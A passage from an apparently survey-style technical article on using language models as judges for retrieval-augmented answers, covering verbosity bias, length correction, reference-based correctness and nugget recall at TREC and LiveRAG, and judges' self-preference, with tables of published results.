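| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% |

Net preference is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. All five judges detected missing content, but Llama and the Gemini models also favoured padded answers. With only 50 pairs, the negative scores for GPT-4o and Claude are too small to establish a preference for brevity. In 16 of the pairs, the "expanded" version was also apparently shorter than the original.

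### From GPT-4 to the judges of 2026

*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) reports that in studies from 2023 and 2024, GPT-4 tended to favour the longer of two answers of similar quality and sometimes preferred a long answer that was wrong. According to a 2024 analysis, longer answers won mainly because they contained more information, which would make part of the preference legitimate.

Evidence on newer judges is mixed. Norman and colleagues correlated the difference in length between two chatbot answers with the judge's choice, and found a correlation below 0.011 for all 21 judges, the newest of which date from early 2026. They conclude that verbosity bias has become much smaller, but warn against assuming the same for other instructions or tasks. The result is surprising because a judge that agrees with people should show some preference for longer answers if people do. Without the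 same correlation for human choices, it is hard to tell whether the judges were unbiased or missed some of the value of fuller answers.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that longer medical answers still received much better grades. Among answers to the same question graded by the same judge, doubling the length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better and a rubric score 0.59 higher, after adjusting for which model wrote the answer and where it appeared. On simulated conversations, the gain in rank was between 1.66 and 3.00 places. The study did not hold the medical content constant, so longer answers may have deserved some of this advantage.

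By contrast, *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026) found correlations of at most 0.15 between length and score. GPT-5's answers were two to four times as long as those of two smaller models trained for the task, but the extra length did not raise their scores.

Some reward models, which are trained to score answers, now have the opposite bias and prefer shorter answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on school mathematics problems, using pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution. An older model, DeBERTa, was right 83.7% of the time when the correct solution was the longer one and 49.5% when it was the shorter one. For a newer Llama-based model from AllenAI, the figures were 56.2% and 81.2%. Reward models are not zero-shot judges, but the difference between these two shows that a developer shouldn't assume whether a model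 prefers long or short answers.

Length can also make judging harder without favouring either answer. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) tested four recent models on six datasets. On three datasets, accuracy generally fell as the texts got longer. It peaked at moderate lengths on one and showed no consistent decline on the other two.

A length bias does not always change the ranking of systems. In *AudioJudge* (2025), every judge model preferred longer spoken answers among pairs that people had rated as ties, yet the ranking of systems correlated with the human ranking above 0.9. Ties made up only about a fifth of the data, and the bias did not favour particular systems, as it would if one system gave much longer answers than the rest.

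### Correcting scores for length

Length-controlled scoring removes the estimated effect of length after the judge has graded. Dubois and colleagues introduced it in 2024 for AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares chatbot answers. The method fits a statistical model that predicts the judge's choice from the systems being compared and the difference in answer length, then uses that model to predict the choice at equal length.

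Developers can apply the same idea to separate grades. Suppose system B writes answers twice as long as system A's and scores 6 points higher. If doubling the length usually adds 4 points, B's adjusted lead is 2 points. But if those 4 points came from extra facts, the correction should not remove them. Developers can avoid this problem by estimating the effect of length from pairs of answers that differ only in padding, provided the padding resembles what the systems write.

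Wang, Ren and colleagues correct for length while training a system to write fuller answers. Their software first scores an answer by the share of key points it covers. If the answer's length l exceeds a limit l₀, the software reduces the score:

adjusted score = score × exp(−k × ((l − l₀) / τ)^m)

The constants k, τ and m determine how quickly the score falls. Without this penalty, the model wrote longer and longer answers while its score hardly changed. The formula is easy to apply, but someone has to choose the limit, and a complex question may need a longer answer than a simple one.

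A simpler approach is to limit the length of the answers themselves, as TREC 2025 did with a maximum of 400 words. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests cutting answers to a fixed length before judging. This is risky for retrieval-augmented answers because it may remove facts or citations that the user would have seen.

### Telling the judge to ignore length

The same guide recommends instructing the judge to penalise unnecessary length. The instruction is easy to add, but there is little evidence that it works. *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (2025) told GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 not to consider length when they compared simulated interviews. Longer interviews did very slightly worse, but interviews with longer individual turns did better, and that effect was stronger. The paper concludes that the instruction was effective. But its regressions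 cover only judgments made with the instruction, so they can't show how much difference the instruction made.

More elaborate prompts can increase verbosity bias. When Soumik asked for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's net preference for the longer answer rose from −0.04 to +0.26. A prompt that combined reasoning with a scoring rubric and presented the answers in both orders raised it to +0.28, and raised Claude Sonnet 4's from −0.12 to +0.14. The rubric included completeness and depth of reasoning, which may have encouraged the judges to reward elaboration. No strategy reduced the bias in every model.

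A developer can test an instruction about length by having the judge grade the same padded pairs with and without it. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) includes a suitable prompt for creating these pairs, which asks for redundant sentences that add no new information. The test also needs pairs in which the shorter answer lacks important facts, because the instruction could reverse the bias and make the judge prefer every short answer.

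## Correctness and recall against a reference answer

If the reference answer is correct, a judge can grade correctness and recall without any knowledge of the subject, because it only has to compare the answer with the reference. The judge picks out the facts in the reference that answer the question and looks for each of them in the answer, however they are worded. It also checks whether anything in the answer conflicts with the reference.

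Turning these findings into a grade is harder. If the only grades are "correct" and "incorrect", the judge has to decide whether an answer that names only three of the seven molecules that bind to EGFR is incorrect. A middle grade avoids that choice but, like the CCRS correctness score, mixes correctness with recall. Extra material in an answer causes a different problem, because a reference that only lists molecules can't confirm or refute a sentence about where in the body EGFR occurs.

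### Exact match compared with a judge

Exact match, which makes up 70% of the CCRS correctness formula, needs no judge. Ross, van der Vegt and Koopman (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, scored 171,228 answers with both exact match and a judge, Qwen2.5-32B. The questions were about invented events, so the models that wrote the answers could not know the facts from training. Conditions were nearly ideal for exact match because half of the reference answers were at most two words long and the prompt asked for the shortest correct answer.

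The two methods still disagreed on 32.0% of the answers. In every case, the judge accepted an answer that did not match the reference word for word.

Scoring answers by exact match alone could also have reversed the study's conclusion that extra documents helped. When Llama-3.1-8B received five documents from different genres, such as news and blogs, instead of one, its judged correctness rose from 72.6% to 87.8%. Token recall, the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer, also rose, but exact match fell as the number of documents grew because the answers became longer.

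Ross and colleagues report no human check of the judge, so it is unclear how many of the answers it accepted were correct. They leniently told the judge to accept an answer that gave the reference answer "among a short list of items", so a system that listed several guesses could have passed.

### Fifty-four judges on the same answers

The largest comparison of model judges with human graders on this task is NVIDIA's *Judge's Verdict*, from October 2025. It uses 1,994 questions from six collections, on subjects including general knowledge, technical support and company documents. Four models generated the answers, and three trained annotators graded each one against the reference. They gave 1 to an answer that fully addressed the question, 0.5 to a partial answer, and 0 to one that failed to address it or conflicted with the facts.

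Each of the 54 judges graded every answer twice, with the order of the answer and the reference swapped, and its final grade was the average of the two. The researchers then calculated each judge's kappa with each of the three annotators and averaged the results. The average kappa between annotators was 0.801.

| Judge | Year of release | Correlation with human grades | Kappa | Top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
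| Mixtral-8x22B | 2024 | 0.879 | 0.813 | Yes |
| Llama-3-70B | 2024 | 0.880 | 0.811 | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 0.874 | 0.806 | Yes |
| GPT-4.1 | 2025 | 0.862 | 0.792 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2025 | 0.847 | 0.768 | Yes |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 2025 | 0.833 | 0.756 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 0.818 | 0.728 | No |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 0.811 | 0.723 | No |
| GPT-5 chat | 2025 | 0.809 | 0.720 | No |

Newer models did not rank higher. GPT-5 chat came just below GPT-4, which was more than two years older, and two open models from early 2024 had the highest kappas in the table. One, Mixtral-8x22B, had also written some of the answers. The other, Llama-3-70B, was the judge in CCRS. Its kappa suggests that it could compare an answer with a reference competently, although CCRS used a different prompt and a much longer scale.

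Kappa measures how closely a judge agrees with these particular annotators, so the ranking doesn't show that GPT-5 chat understood the answers less well. A judge would also lose points for being stricter about what counts as a full answer, or for catching errors the annotators missed. The averaging may also have lowered some judges' scores. If a judge gave 1 in one order and 0.5 in the other, its final grade was 0.75, which no annotator could give. Unless the software rounded such grades, the kappa formula in the paper would count them as disagreements with every annotator.

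### Why a high correlation is not enough

Nine of the judges that reached the required correlation of 0.80 then failed the test based on kappa. An invented example shows how far the two statistics can diverge. Suppose a harsh judge grades 100 answers on the NVIDIA scale:

| Number of answers | Human grade | Judge's grade |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 |

The correlation is 0.92, higher than that of any judge in the NVIDIA test. But judge and human agree on only 20 answers, as many as expected by chance (12% on the middle grade and 8% on the lowest), so kappa is 0. The judge would never grade an answer as fully correct, and its average grade is 0.30, compared with the human average of 0.70.

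To enter the top tier, a judge also had to do well on a score that compares its kappa with those of the annotators:

z = (judge's kappa − average human kappa) / standard deviation of the human kappas

Twenty-three judges scored between −1 and 1, which *Judge's Verdict* calls "human-like". Another four scored above 1 and agreed with the annotators more than the annotators agreed with each other. These four may make fewer careless mistakes than a person does, or they may follow the majority view and miss good reasons for disagreement. The paper doesn't determine which. Their advantage is small, at most 0.813 against 0.801.

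The boundary of the top tier is imprecise. The standard deviation comes from only three numbers, one for each pair of the three annotators. Qwen2.5-32B entered the tier with a kappa of 0.753, while Mixtral-8x7B missed it with 0.754, because the human baseline varied with the judge under test. The published formula for that baseline uses only the human grades. Kappa is therefore more useful than the tier to a developer choosing a judge.

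### Why reported agreement varies

Later tests of other judges found both much higher and much lower agreement. A good part of the difference is due to the questions the judges were asked.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, studied whether retrieval makes models more willing to answer harmful questions. Their judge, Claude Opus 4.7, marked each answer true or false by comparing it with a short summary of the expected content. Two people checked 100 of the verdicts:

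| Study | Judge | Grades | Exact agreement | Kappa with people | Kappa between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RAG-Safety-Bench* | Claude Opus 4.7 | True or false | 95–96% | 0.90–0.92 | 0.94 |
| *Judge's Verdict* | Mixtral-8x22B (highest kappa) | 0, 0.5 or 1 | Not reported | 0.81 | 0.80 |

The true-or-false rule made the judge's decision easy, because an answer counted as true if it contained at least one of the specific names in the reference, or one workable method. "EGF" alone would be a correct answer to the EGFR question, so the judge did not have to assess how much was missing. Many of the false answers were probably easy to judge too, because the researchers' software flagged 4,065 of the 6,920 responses as refusals. The researchers also drew the 100 answers from both the true and the false group, which avoids the uneven mix that tends to lower kappa.

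In the same project, Claude Sonnet 4.6 sorted refusals by reason, such as safety or a lack of information. Its kappa with the two people was only 0.71 to 0.73, compared with 0.86 between the two people. In nearly all the disputed cases, the people thought the response was not really a refusal. The instruction required the judge to choose among reasons for refusing, so it had no clear way to label a response as not a refusal.

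Open answers on a longer scale produce lower agreement. Hauck, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested a system that answers German questions about the world of a fantasy role-playing game. Their judge, Qwen3-235B, graded answers from 1 to 5. It saw the source passage as well as the reference, so that it could tell correct extra detail from invention. One of the researchers regraded 50 answers by hand:

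| | Human: 1 | Human: 2 | Human: 3 | Human: 4 | Human: 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: 1 | 12 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Judge: 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Judge: 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Judge: 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Judge: 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 14 |

The grades matched exactly on 66% of the answers and were within one point on 90%. Kappa, calculated from the table, is about 0.55. Weighting each disagreement by the square of its size raises kappa to 0.84, because most disagreements were only one point. If grades of 4 and 5 count as passes and the rest as fails, kappa is about 0.72. The longer scale therefore explains part of the gap from the 0.90 in the harmful-question study, but agreement is still lower when both tasks have only two outcomes. These figures are rough because they come from 50 answers and one human grader.

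When the judge's and human's grades differed by two points or more, the judge's was usually lower. In four of these five cases, the judge gave a 1 and the human gave a 3 or 4. In one of the four, the question was which dragons nest in the mountains along a particular sea coast, and the reference answer was "Westwinddrachen" (west wind dragons). The system named this dragon and quoted the supporting sentence from the source, but the judge gave the answer a 1, while the human gave it a 4.

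Hauck and colleagues suspect that the explanation around the answer triggered the judge's check for contradictions, because their instruction demanded a 1 for any answer that appeared to contradict the reference. Under such a rule, one wrongly perceived contradiction is enough to give an answer the lowest grade. Of the 17 answers the judge graded 1, the human thought four were at least average. A developer using a similar instruction would do well to read the answers with the lowest grade before treating them as failures.

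### Measuring recall with nuggets

Long questions have many good answers, and a single reference text can't represent them all. Nugget recall replaces the text with a list of facts that a good answer should contain. Assessors at TREC first did this by hand in 2003. Pradeep and colleagues automated it for the 2024 track with a program called AutoNuggetizer, which used GPT-4o at each step:

1. The program collects passages that people or a model have labelled as related to the question.
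2. GPT-4o reads the passages in batches and keeps updating a list of up to 30 facts, each 1 to 12 words long, with the most important first.
3. GPT-4o labels each fact "vital" if a good answer must contain it, or "okay" if it is useful but not essential. The program keeps the top 20.
4. GPT-4o compares each system's answer with up to ten facts at a time and decides whether the answer contains each fact fully, partly or not at all.

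The main score counts only vital facts that the answer contains in full:

strict vital recall = vital facts fully contained in the answer / all vital facts

One of the questions was how African rulers contributed to the triangular trade. These are five of the facts on the automatic list, shortened here, with GPT-4o's verdicts on one system's answer:

| Fact about African rulers | Importance | In the answer? |
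|---|---|---|
| They captured people and sold them to Europeans | Vital | Fully |
| They waged wars to capture more people | Vital | No |
| They exchanged captives for firearms | Vital | Partly |
| Their involvement was crucial to the scale of the trade | Vital | Fully |
| The trade increased slavery within Africa | Okay | Partly |

For these five facts alone, strict vital recall is two out of four, or 0.50. The partial match on firearms earns nothing.

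The score also doesn't measure anything in the answer that is not on the list. An answer could contain all four vital facts and several false statements and still score 1. Nugget recall therefore needs a correctness or groundedness grade beside it. The accuracy of nugget recall depends on both writing the right list and matching answers to it correctly.

### The 2024 results

Assessors from NIST graded 45 submissions on 56 questions. For 36 of the questions they edited a list of facts that GPT-4o had drafted, which took about an hour per question. For the other 20 they wrote the list themselves, which took about two and a half hours. They then matched all the answers to the facts without seeing any of the model's verdicts.

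On the 36 questions with edited lists, the fully automatic scores ranked the submissions almost as the assessors' scores did, with a Kendall's tau of 0.887. On the 20 questions with handwritten lists, tau was 0.727. Part of the difference comes from the smaller number of questions, since tau also fell to 0.826 when Pradeep and colleagues used only 20 of the edited lists. The rest may be anchoring, since assessors who edit a model's draft are likely to produce a list close to that draft.

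Lists edited by people helped a great deal in ranking the systems on a single question. The average tau rose from 0.490 when everything was automatic to 0.662 when GPT-4o used these lists and did only the matching. This division of work is practical because a list has to be written only once per question, while the matching has to be repeated for every new answer.

GPT-4o was stricter than the assessors when it matched facts to answers. On the edited lists, the assessors marked 35.6% of the facts fully present and GPT-4o marked 27.2%. The published percentages imply that GPT-4o marked as fully present about two thirds of the facts that the assessors did, and only about 5% of the others. These percentages also give a kappa of about 0.65 for whether a fact is fully present. GPT-4o probably gave the middle label to most of the facts that only the assessors marked fully present. It used that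 label for 18.7% of all the facts, and the assessors used it for 6.6%. No second assessor matched the same answers, so the level of agreement between two people is unknown.

### The 2025 results

For the 2025 track, Upadhyay and colleagues had four models propose facts, GPT-4.1 merge them into one list, and NIST assessors edit the list. The assessors and GPT-4.1 then each matched answers from 20 submissions on 22 requests to the edited lists. Only the matching differed, so any difference between their scores comes from that step.

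This time the model scored all 20 submissions higher than the assessors did, by 3 to 16 points out of 100 and by about 9 on average. The cause of this reversal is unclear, because the judge model was new, the requests were much longer than in 2024, and the assessors may have become stricter. As with groundedness, no single correction suits every judge.

The two rankings were similar overall, with a tau of about 0.83 when calculated from the published scores. But the top two submissions changed places. They came from the groups RMIT-IR and NCSU-LAS:

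| List of facts | Matching | RMIT-IR | NCSU-LAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited by assessors | Assessors | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Edited by assessors | GPT-4.1 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Automatic, from passages that people had labelled | GPT-4.1 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Automatic, from passages that models had labelled | GPT-4.1 | 0.43 | 0.41 |

A gap of two points on 22 requests is too small to show which system was better, so this swap alone might be noise. The other NCSU-LAS submission gives more reason for concern. Its score rose from 0.30 to 0.46, the largest increase, which moved it from sixth place to third. The group's leading submission had the second-largest increase. GPT-4.1 may have graded these two systems more leniently because of something their answers had in common, although the scores can't show what it was. Using a sample of human grades to correct the average inflation would not remove that kind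 of error unless the sample covered each system separately.

In the bottom row of the table, the fully automatic method restored the human order and came close to the human scores, but probably by accident. It used a different list of facts, and across the submissions its scores agreed least with the assessors' scores on strict vital recall. Agreement was strongest when people had edited the lists and only the matching was automatic, as in 2024.

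### How LiveRAG combined a judge with human graders

The organisers of LiveRAG, a competition held in spring 2025, used an automatic judge to select the finalists and people to rank them, because an automatic score shouldn't decide a close result when there are prizes (Carmel, Filice and colleagues, 2025, *SIGIR 2025*). Twenty-five teams each had two hours to answer 500 new questions from a fixed collection of 15 million web documents, and all had to write their answers with the same small model, Falcon3-10B. Another program had generated the questions and reference answers from the documents.

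The judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, broke each reference answer into claims and sorted them by their value for the question. It gave each claim 1 if the team's answer implied it, 0 if the answer did not address it and −1 if the answer contradicted it. Two formulas turned this into a grade:

coverage = 0.7 × average for direct claims + 0.3 × average for useful claims

relatedness = direct claims in the answer / (direct claims + useless claims in the answer)

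Correctness was the harmonic mean of the two, rescaled to run from −1 to 2. The harmonic mean is low if either value is low. If a reference had no merely useful claims, the direct claims received all the weight.

The EGFR answer that names three of the seven molecules has a coverage of 3/7, a relatedness of 1 and a harmonic mean of 0.60. If it also named nerve growth factor, which does not bind to EGFR, the score would probably stay at 0.60, because the false claim responds directly to the question and contradicts none of the seven names. Despite its name, this correctness grade mostly measures recall and relevance. The contest's separate groundedness score would fall because of the false name only if no retrieved passage contained it.

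The teams competed in two sessions that had only 105 questions in common. The 13 teams with the highest correctness scores went on to the second stage, where more than a dozen annotators rated their answers to the shared questions for coverage, relatedness and general quality, each from 0 to 2. For each question, the organisers gave teams points based on how their ratings ranked against each other, and each team's average determined its final place.

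On the shared questions, the judge's correctness scores correlated with the final human scores at 0.88. Carmel and colleagues take this as support for their automatic method, and the judge did identify the same four leading teams as the annotators. Within that group the order changed:

| Team | Human score | Human rank | Judge's correctness | Judge's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMIT-ADMS | 7.71 | 1 | 1.121 | 3 |
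| RAGtifier | 7.35 | 2 | 1.140 | 1 |
| UDInfo | 7.24 | 3 | 1.110 | 4 |
| Magikarp | 7.08 | 4 | 1.122 | 2 |
| Ped100X | 6.23 | 5 | 0.788 | 10 |
| Emorag | 4.68 | 13 | 0.854 | 8 |

The correlation of 0.88 depends heavily on the wide gap between these four leaders and the other nine finalists. Among those nine, the published scores give a correlation of only about 0.47. Kendall's tau for all 13 is about 0.56, which means the judge and the annotators ordered 17 of the 78 pairs of teams differently. Some of this disagreement is noise from using only 105 questions. The annotators also graded fluency and other aspects of quality that the judge's formula left out, so perfect agreement was not possible.

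The human stage changed who won. On the judge's scores for the shared questions, RMIT-ADMS would have come third, 0.019 points behind the leader on a scale spanning three points. Dividing the work this way was sensible because the judge separated strong systems from weak ones with little effort and people decided the close cases. Its weakness was that no annotator graded the 12 teams ranked below 13th, so a team that the judge underrated as badly as it underrated Ped100X could have missed the final without anyone noticing.

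## Self-preference: do judges favour text from their own model family?

Every LiveRAG team had to generate its answers with the same model, so a judge biased towards one model family's writing could not have favoured one team over another for that reason. Most developers lack this protection because they compare systems built on different models, and they often use one of those models as the judge.

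Self-preference means that a judge scores text from itself or its model family higher than the text deserves. A judge that gives its own answers the highest scores may be grading correctly, because a strong model can also write the best answers.

### Why a raw comparison misleads

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had models from four families answer 194 general prompts. A judge from each family then compared the answers in pairs. No judge saw answers it had written itself, so the study measures preference for a family. These are the results for two of the families, with a tie counting as half a win:

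| | Qwen 2.5 | Yi 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Wins its own family's judge gave it | 62.0% | 49.7% |
| Wins the same judge gave the other families | 46.0% | 50.1% |
| **Raw difference** | **+16.0** | **−0.4** |
| Wins the other families' judges gave it | 54.4% | 42.1% |
| **Difference between judges** | **+7.6** | **+7.6** |

The raw difference mostly reflected which family wrote better answers, since it correlated with answer quality at 0.95 across the four families. It made the Qwen judge look heavily biased and the Yi judge look fair, but the other judges also rated Qwen's answers highly and Yi's poorly. When the answers stayed the same and only the judge changed, Qwen and Yi each gained 7.6 points from having their own family's judge. This corrected gain was 3.4 points for Llama and 8.4 for Gemma.

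Even the corrected figure shows only that a judge is more generous to its own family's answers than other judges are, and the other judges could be wrong. As a check, Awuni and colleagues added human verdicts on 248 of the pairs to their statistical model, and the family effect stayed almost the same.

### Subtracting a gold-standard grade

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, compare the judge with a gold standard, a trusted verdict on the same answers:

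DBG score = judge's win rate for its own answers − gold-standard win rate for those answers

The gold standard combines the votes of three other models. In one test, Qwen2.5-72B compared its answers with those of Llama-3.1-70B and chose its own 52.3% of the time. The gold standard chose Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so Qwen's DBG score is −2.2 points, which means it slightly underrated its own answers. Llama chose Qwen's answers only 50.0% of the time, so a comparison of the two models' judgments alone would have made Qwen look biased towards itself.

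The DBG score is based on the assumption that a judge's choice depends on the real quality gap δ between the answers and on the judge's bias b. The judge picks its own answer with probability σ(δ + b), where σ is the logistic function, and an unbiased judge would pick it with probability σ(δ). The score is the average difference between these two probabilities. The same bias therefore has less effect when one answer is clearly better. A b of 0.5 adds 12 percentage points when the answers are equally good, but only 2 when an unbiased judge would already pick the judge's own answer 95% of the time.

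The gold standard matched human annotators on only 74 of 100 pairs. A more serious problem is that the DBG score also counts ordinary mistakes as self-preference. A judge that guessed at random would choose its own answer half the time, so if its answers deserved to win only 8% of the time, it would score 42 points without favouring them. Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that larger judges are fairer because Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 41.7 points and the 14B version only 2.1, but random guessing could also explain the smaller model's score.

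### The sceptical reply

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for such mistakes. They measured how likely the judge was to choose its own answer when that answer was worse than a rival's. Then they replaced the judge's answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. They counted only the extra probability the judge gave its own answer as self-preference.

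| Judge | Task | Probability of choosing its own inferior answer | Extra probability compared with another model's inferior answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics | 32.9% | −4.7 points |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | General instructions | 22.3% | +11.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Multiple-choice questions | 62.0% | +19.3 points |

On average, the control removed 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and about half of the experiments no longer showed a statistically significant effect. Much of the earlier evidence therefore showed that judges did poorly on hard questions, regardless of who wrote the answers.

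The 89.6% is an average that includes reductions of more than 100%, so judges that disfavoured their own answers offset those that favoured them, and the bias isn't necessarily negligible in every judge. A remaining preference of 19 points could easily change a ranking. Roytburg and colleagues accept that self-preference exists, and found that it was generally stronger in larger models after applying the control. Most of their judges date from 2024 or earlier.

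### Checklists and medical answers

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether yes-or-no criteria prevent the bias. Twelve judges decided, among other things, whether computer programs would pass particular tests, and software established the truth. The study compares two error rates:

self-preference ratio = share of its own failures the judge wrongly passes / share of unrelated models' failures it wrongly passes

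A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The ratio was 20 for GPT-5, 6 for GPT-OSS-120B, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 1 for Gemma 3 27B. GPT-5's ratio is less alarming than it looks, because 97% of its verdicts were correct and the ratio compares two small error rates. Failures by a strong coding model may also be harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how hard they were to judge, GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three groups and fell to 0 in the easiest. On simple instructions such as "no commas", its ratio was 1.5, with an interval that included 1.

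The study also used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by people, and took a majority vote of five models as the reference. After adjusting for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 extra points out of 100 and the small Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9. The two Llama judges showed no strong preference for themselves. GPT-5 gave GPT-OSS-120B, another OpenAI model, 1.5 points less than the reference did, so a judge that favours its own text does not always favour text from other models in its family.

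*The Judge Is Not Impartial*, which came up earlier for its results on length, had eight current models answer 620 questions from clinicians and rank all eight answers. Its main measure keeps the answer fixed:

rank bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own judge

All eight judges favoured themselves, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

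Self-preference is less consistent in the scores. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the other judges did, but scored them 0.75 points lower on a scale of 0 to 5. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored its own answers 0.67 points higher than the other judges did. A strict judge gives low scores to all answers, including its own, so the score difference mixes severity with self-preference. Developers who collect separate grades should therefore compare a judge's scores for its own answers with its scores for other models' answers. The study has no completed physician review, so it can't show whether the model that wrote an answer or the other seven judges assessed it more accurately.

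Other studies found weaker self-preference, none, or the reverse. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) subtracted human scores and found no family preference in Llama, Qwen or Sarvam judges. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Gemma judge raised its family's win rate by 3.8 points and a Llama judge by 2.6, but a Qwen judge lowered its family's by 2.8. *Play Favorites* (2025) estimated a positive bias for GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a negative one for Llama 3 8B. Some judges show self-preference on some tasks, but a figure from one model or task is a poor guide to another.

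### Possible causes

Judges may favour their own text because they recognise it. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was related to how well a judge could identify its own output. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of telling a judge who the author is. Ten models each selected 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200, so the selections contained none of the models' own wording. The same models then graded the selections on a seven-point scale.

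When the judges weren't told which model had made each selection, self-preference was 0.003 points after adjustment for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges. This figure excludes two judges that gave almost everything the same scores. Including them raises it to 0.18 points. The researchers then labelled each selection as the judge's own or another model's, sometimes falsely. The "own" label produced scores 0.43 points higher than the "other" label, whichever model had made the selection. On research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points out of ten but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12.

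In the medical study, by contrast, naming the models slightly reduced the average rank bias, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. The two results are compatible, because labelling an answer "your own" tells the judge directly that it is the author, whereas it may not recognise a name such as "GPT-5.6 Sol" as its own. Most of the medical bias was present without names, so explicit labels can't be its main cause.

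Familiar style may explain more. Awuni and colleagues found that tokens in same-family answers were on average about twice as probable to the judge as those in other answers. Accounting for this difference in their statistical model reduced the family effect by 61%. This doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, because good answers may also be more predictable. Chen, Wang and colleagues found stronger evidence by changing the style. When they had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same "attractive" style, the DBG score of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points.

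Chae and colleagues doubt that familiarity explains self-preference, because each model selected story ingredients in a recognisable pattern, yet the judges did not prefer their own selections. But a familiar choice of ingredients is a much weaker cue than familiar wording throughout an answer.

Self-preference may also come from repeated errors, since a model that misunderstands a question while writing may well misunderstand it again while grading. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that judges favoured their own wrong answers mainly on questions they were bad at answering. Repeated errors would also fit GPT-5's results on code. But in the control used by Roytburg and colleagues, judges often accepted other models' wrong answers to the same questions too, which limits how much repeated errors can explain. The results were similar when the control used only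 answers that reached the same wrong conclusion as the judge's, so agreement with the conclusion can't account for all of the remaining preference.

### Does retrieved evidence remove the bias?

Retrieved context lets the judge check an answer against sources, so it need not rely only on its own preferences. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024) concluded in *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation* that self-preference had no significant effect when models work with retrieved passages. But they tested how models rate and use source passages, not how they grade generated answers. The models they tested, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B, are also very old.

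GPT-3.5 and Llama rated human-written passages and rewrites of them by both models. When prompted to rate general quality, both models rated the rewrites higher. GPT-3.5 rated Llama's rewrites above its own, so this was more a preference for machine-written text than for its own. When the models were prompted to rate how well a passage answered a question, GPT-3.5's preference disappeared. Llama's preference for its own passages over human ones grew from 0.24 to 0.56 points on a five-point scale for one set of questions and shrank from 0.37 to 0.23 for the other.

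In a further experiment, the models answered questions from two conflicting passages. They relied on a true human-written passage over their own false one in 67% to 81% of cases. But when both passages were false, they chose their own 63% to 68% of the time on one set of questions. GPT-3.5 also chose its own passages 75% to 86% of the time when it had written them specifically to answer the question. Self-preference was weaker when the passages differed in factual accuracy, but could return when they did not. These results do not fully support the claim in the paper's title.

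Pombal and colleagues later found self-preference even where software could verify every verdict, which suggests that checkable facts do not fully protect against it. On HealthBench, though, criteria about accuracy produced less self-preference than criteria about communication. Scores for groundedness and correctness may therefore be less affected than scores for relevance and density, which depend more on the judge's taste. Shared knowledge could still bias groundedness scores. If a system adds epigen to its answer about EGFR from memory, a judge from the same family may have learned the same fact and miss that no passage mentions it.

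Direct evidence on retrieval-augmented answers is thin. The medical study gave its models only the question, with no retrieved passages. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) used GPT-5.1 to write answers and to grade their groundedness. On 50 questions, the average groundedness score was 0.879 from GPT-5.1 and 0.860 from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The gap is small and may only mean that GPT-5.1 is a more lenient grader, which the comparison could not rule out because it included no answers from another model. A proper test would have models from several families answer questions using the same passages, have judges from those families grade all the answers, and compare their grades with human ones.

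### When the judge and a system share a family

The Llama judge in CCRS ranked Mistral above the Llama systems, but it could still have been biased towards Llama if Mistral's answers were better by enough to outweigh the bias. Llama judges have shown little or no self-preference in several of the studies above, but nobody has measured it for this judge and prompt.

A developer can look for such an effect by having a judge from a third family grade the same answers. In this invented example, the Llama judge is more generous to both systems:

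| | Llama judge | Judge from a third family |
|---|---|---|
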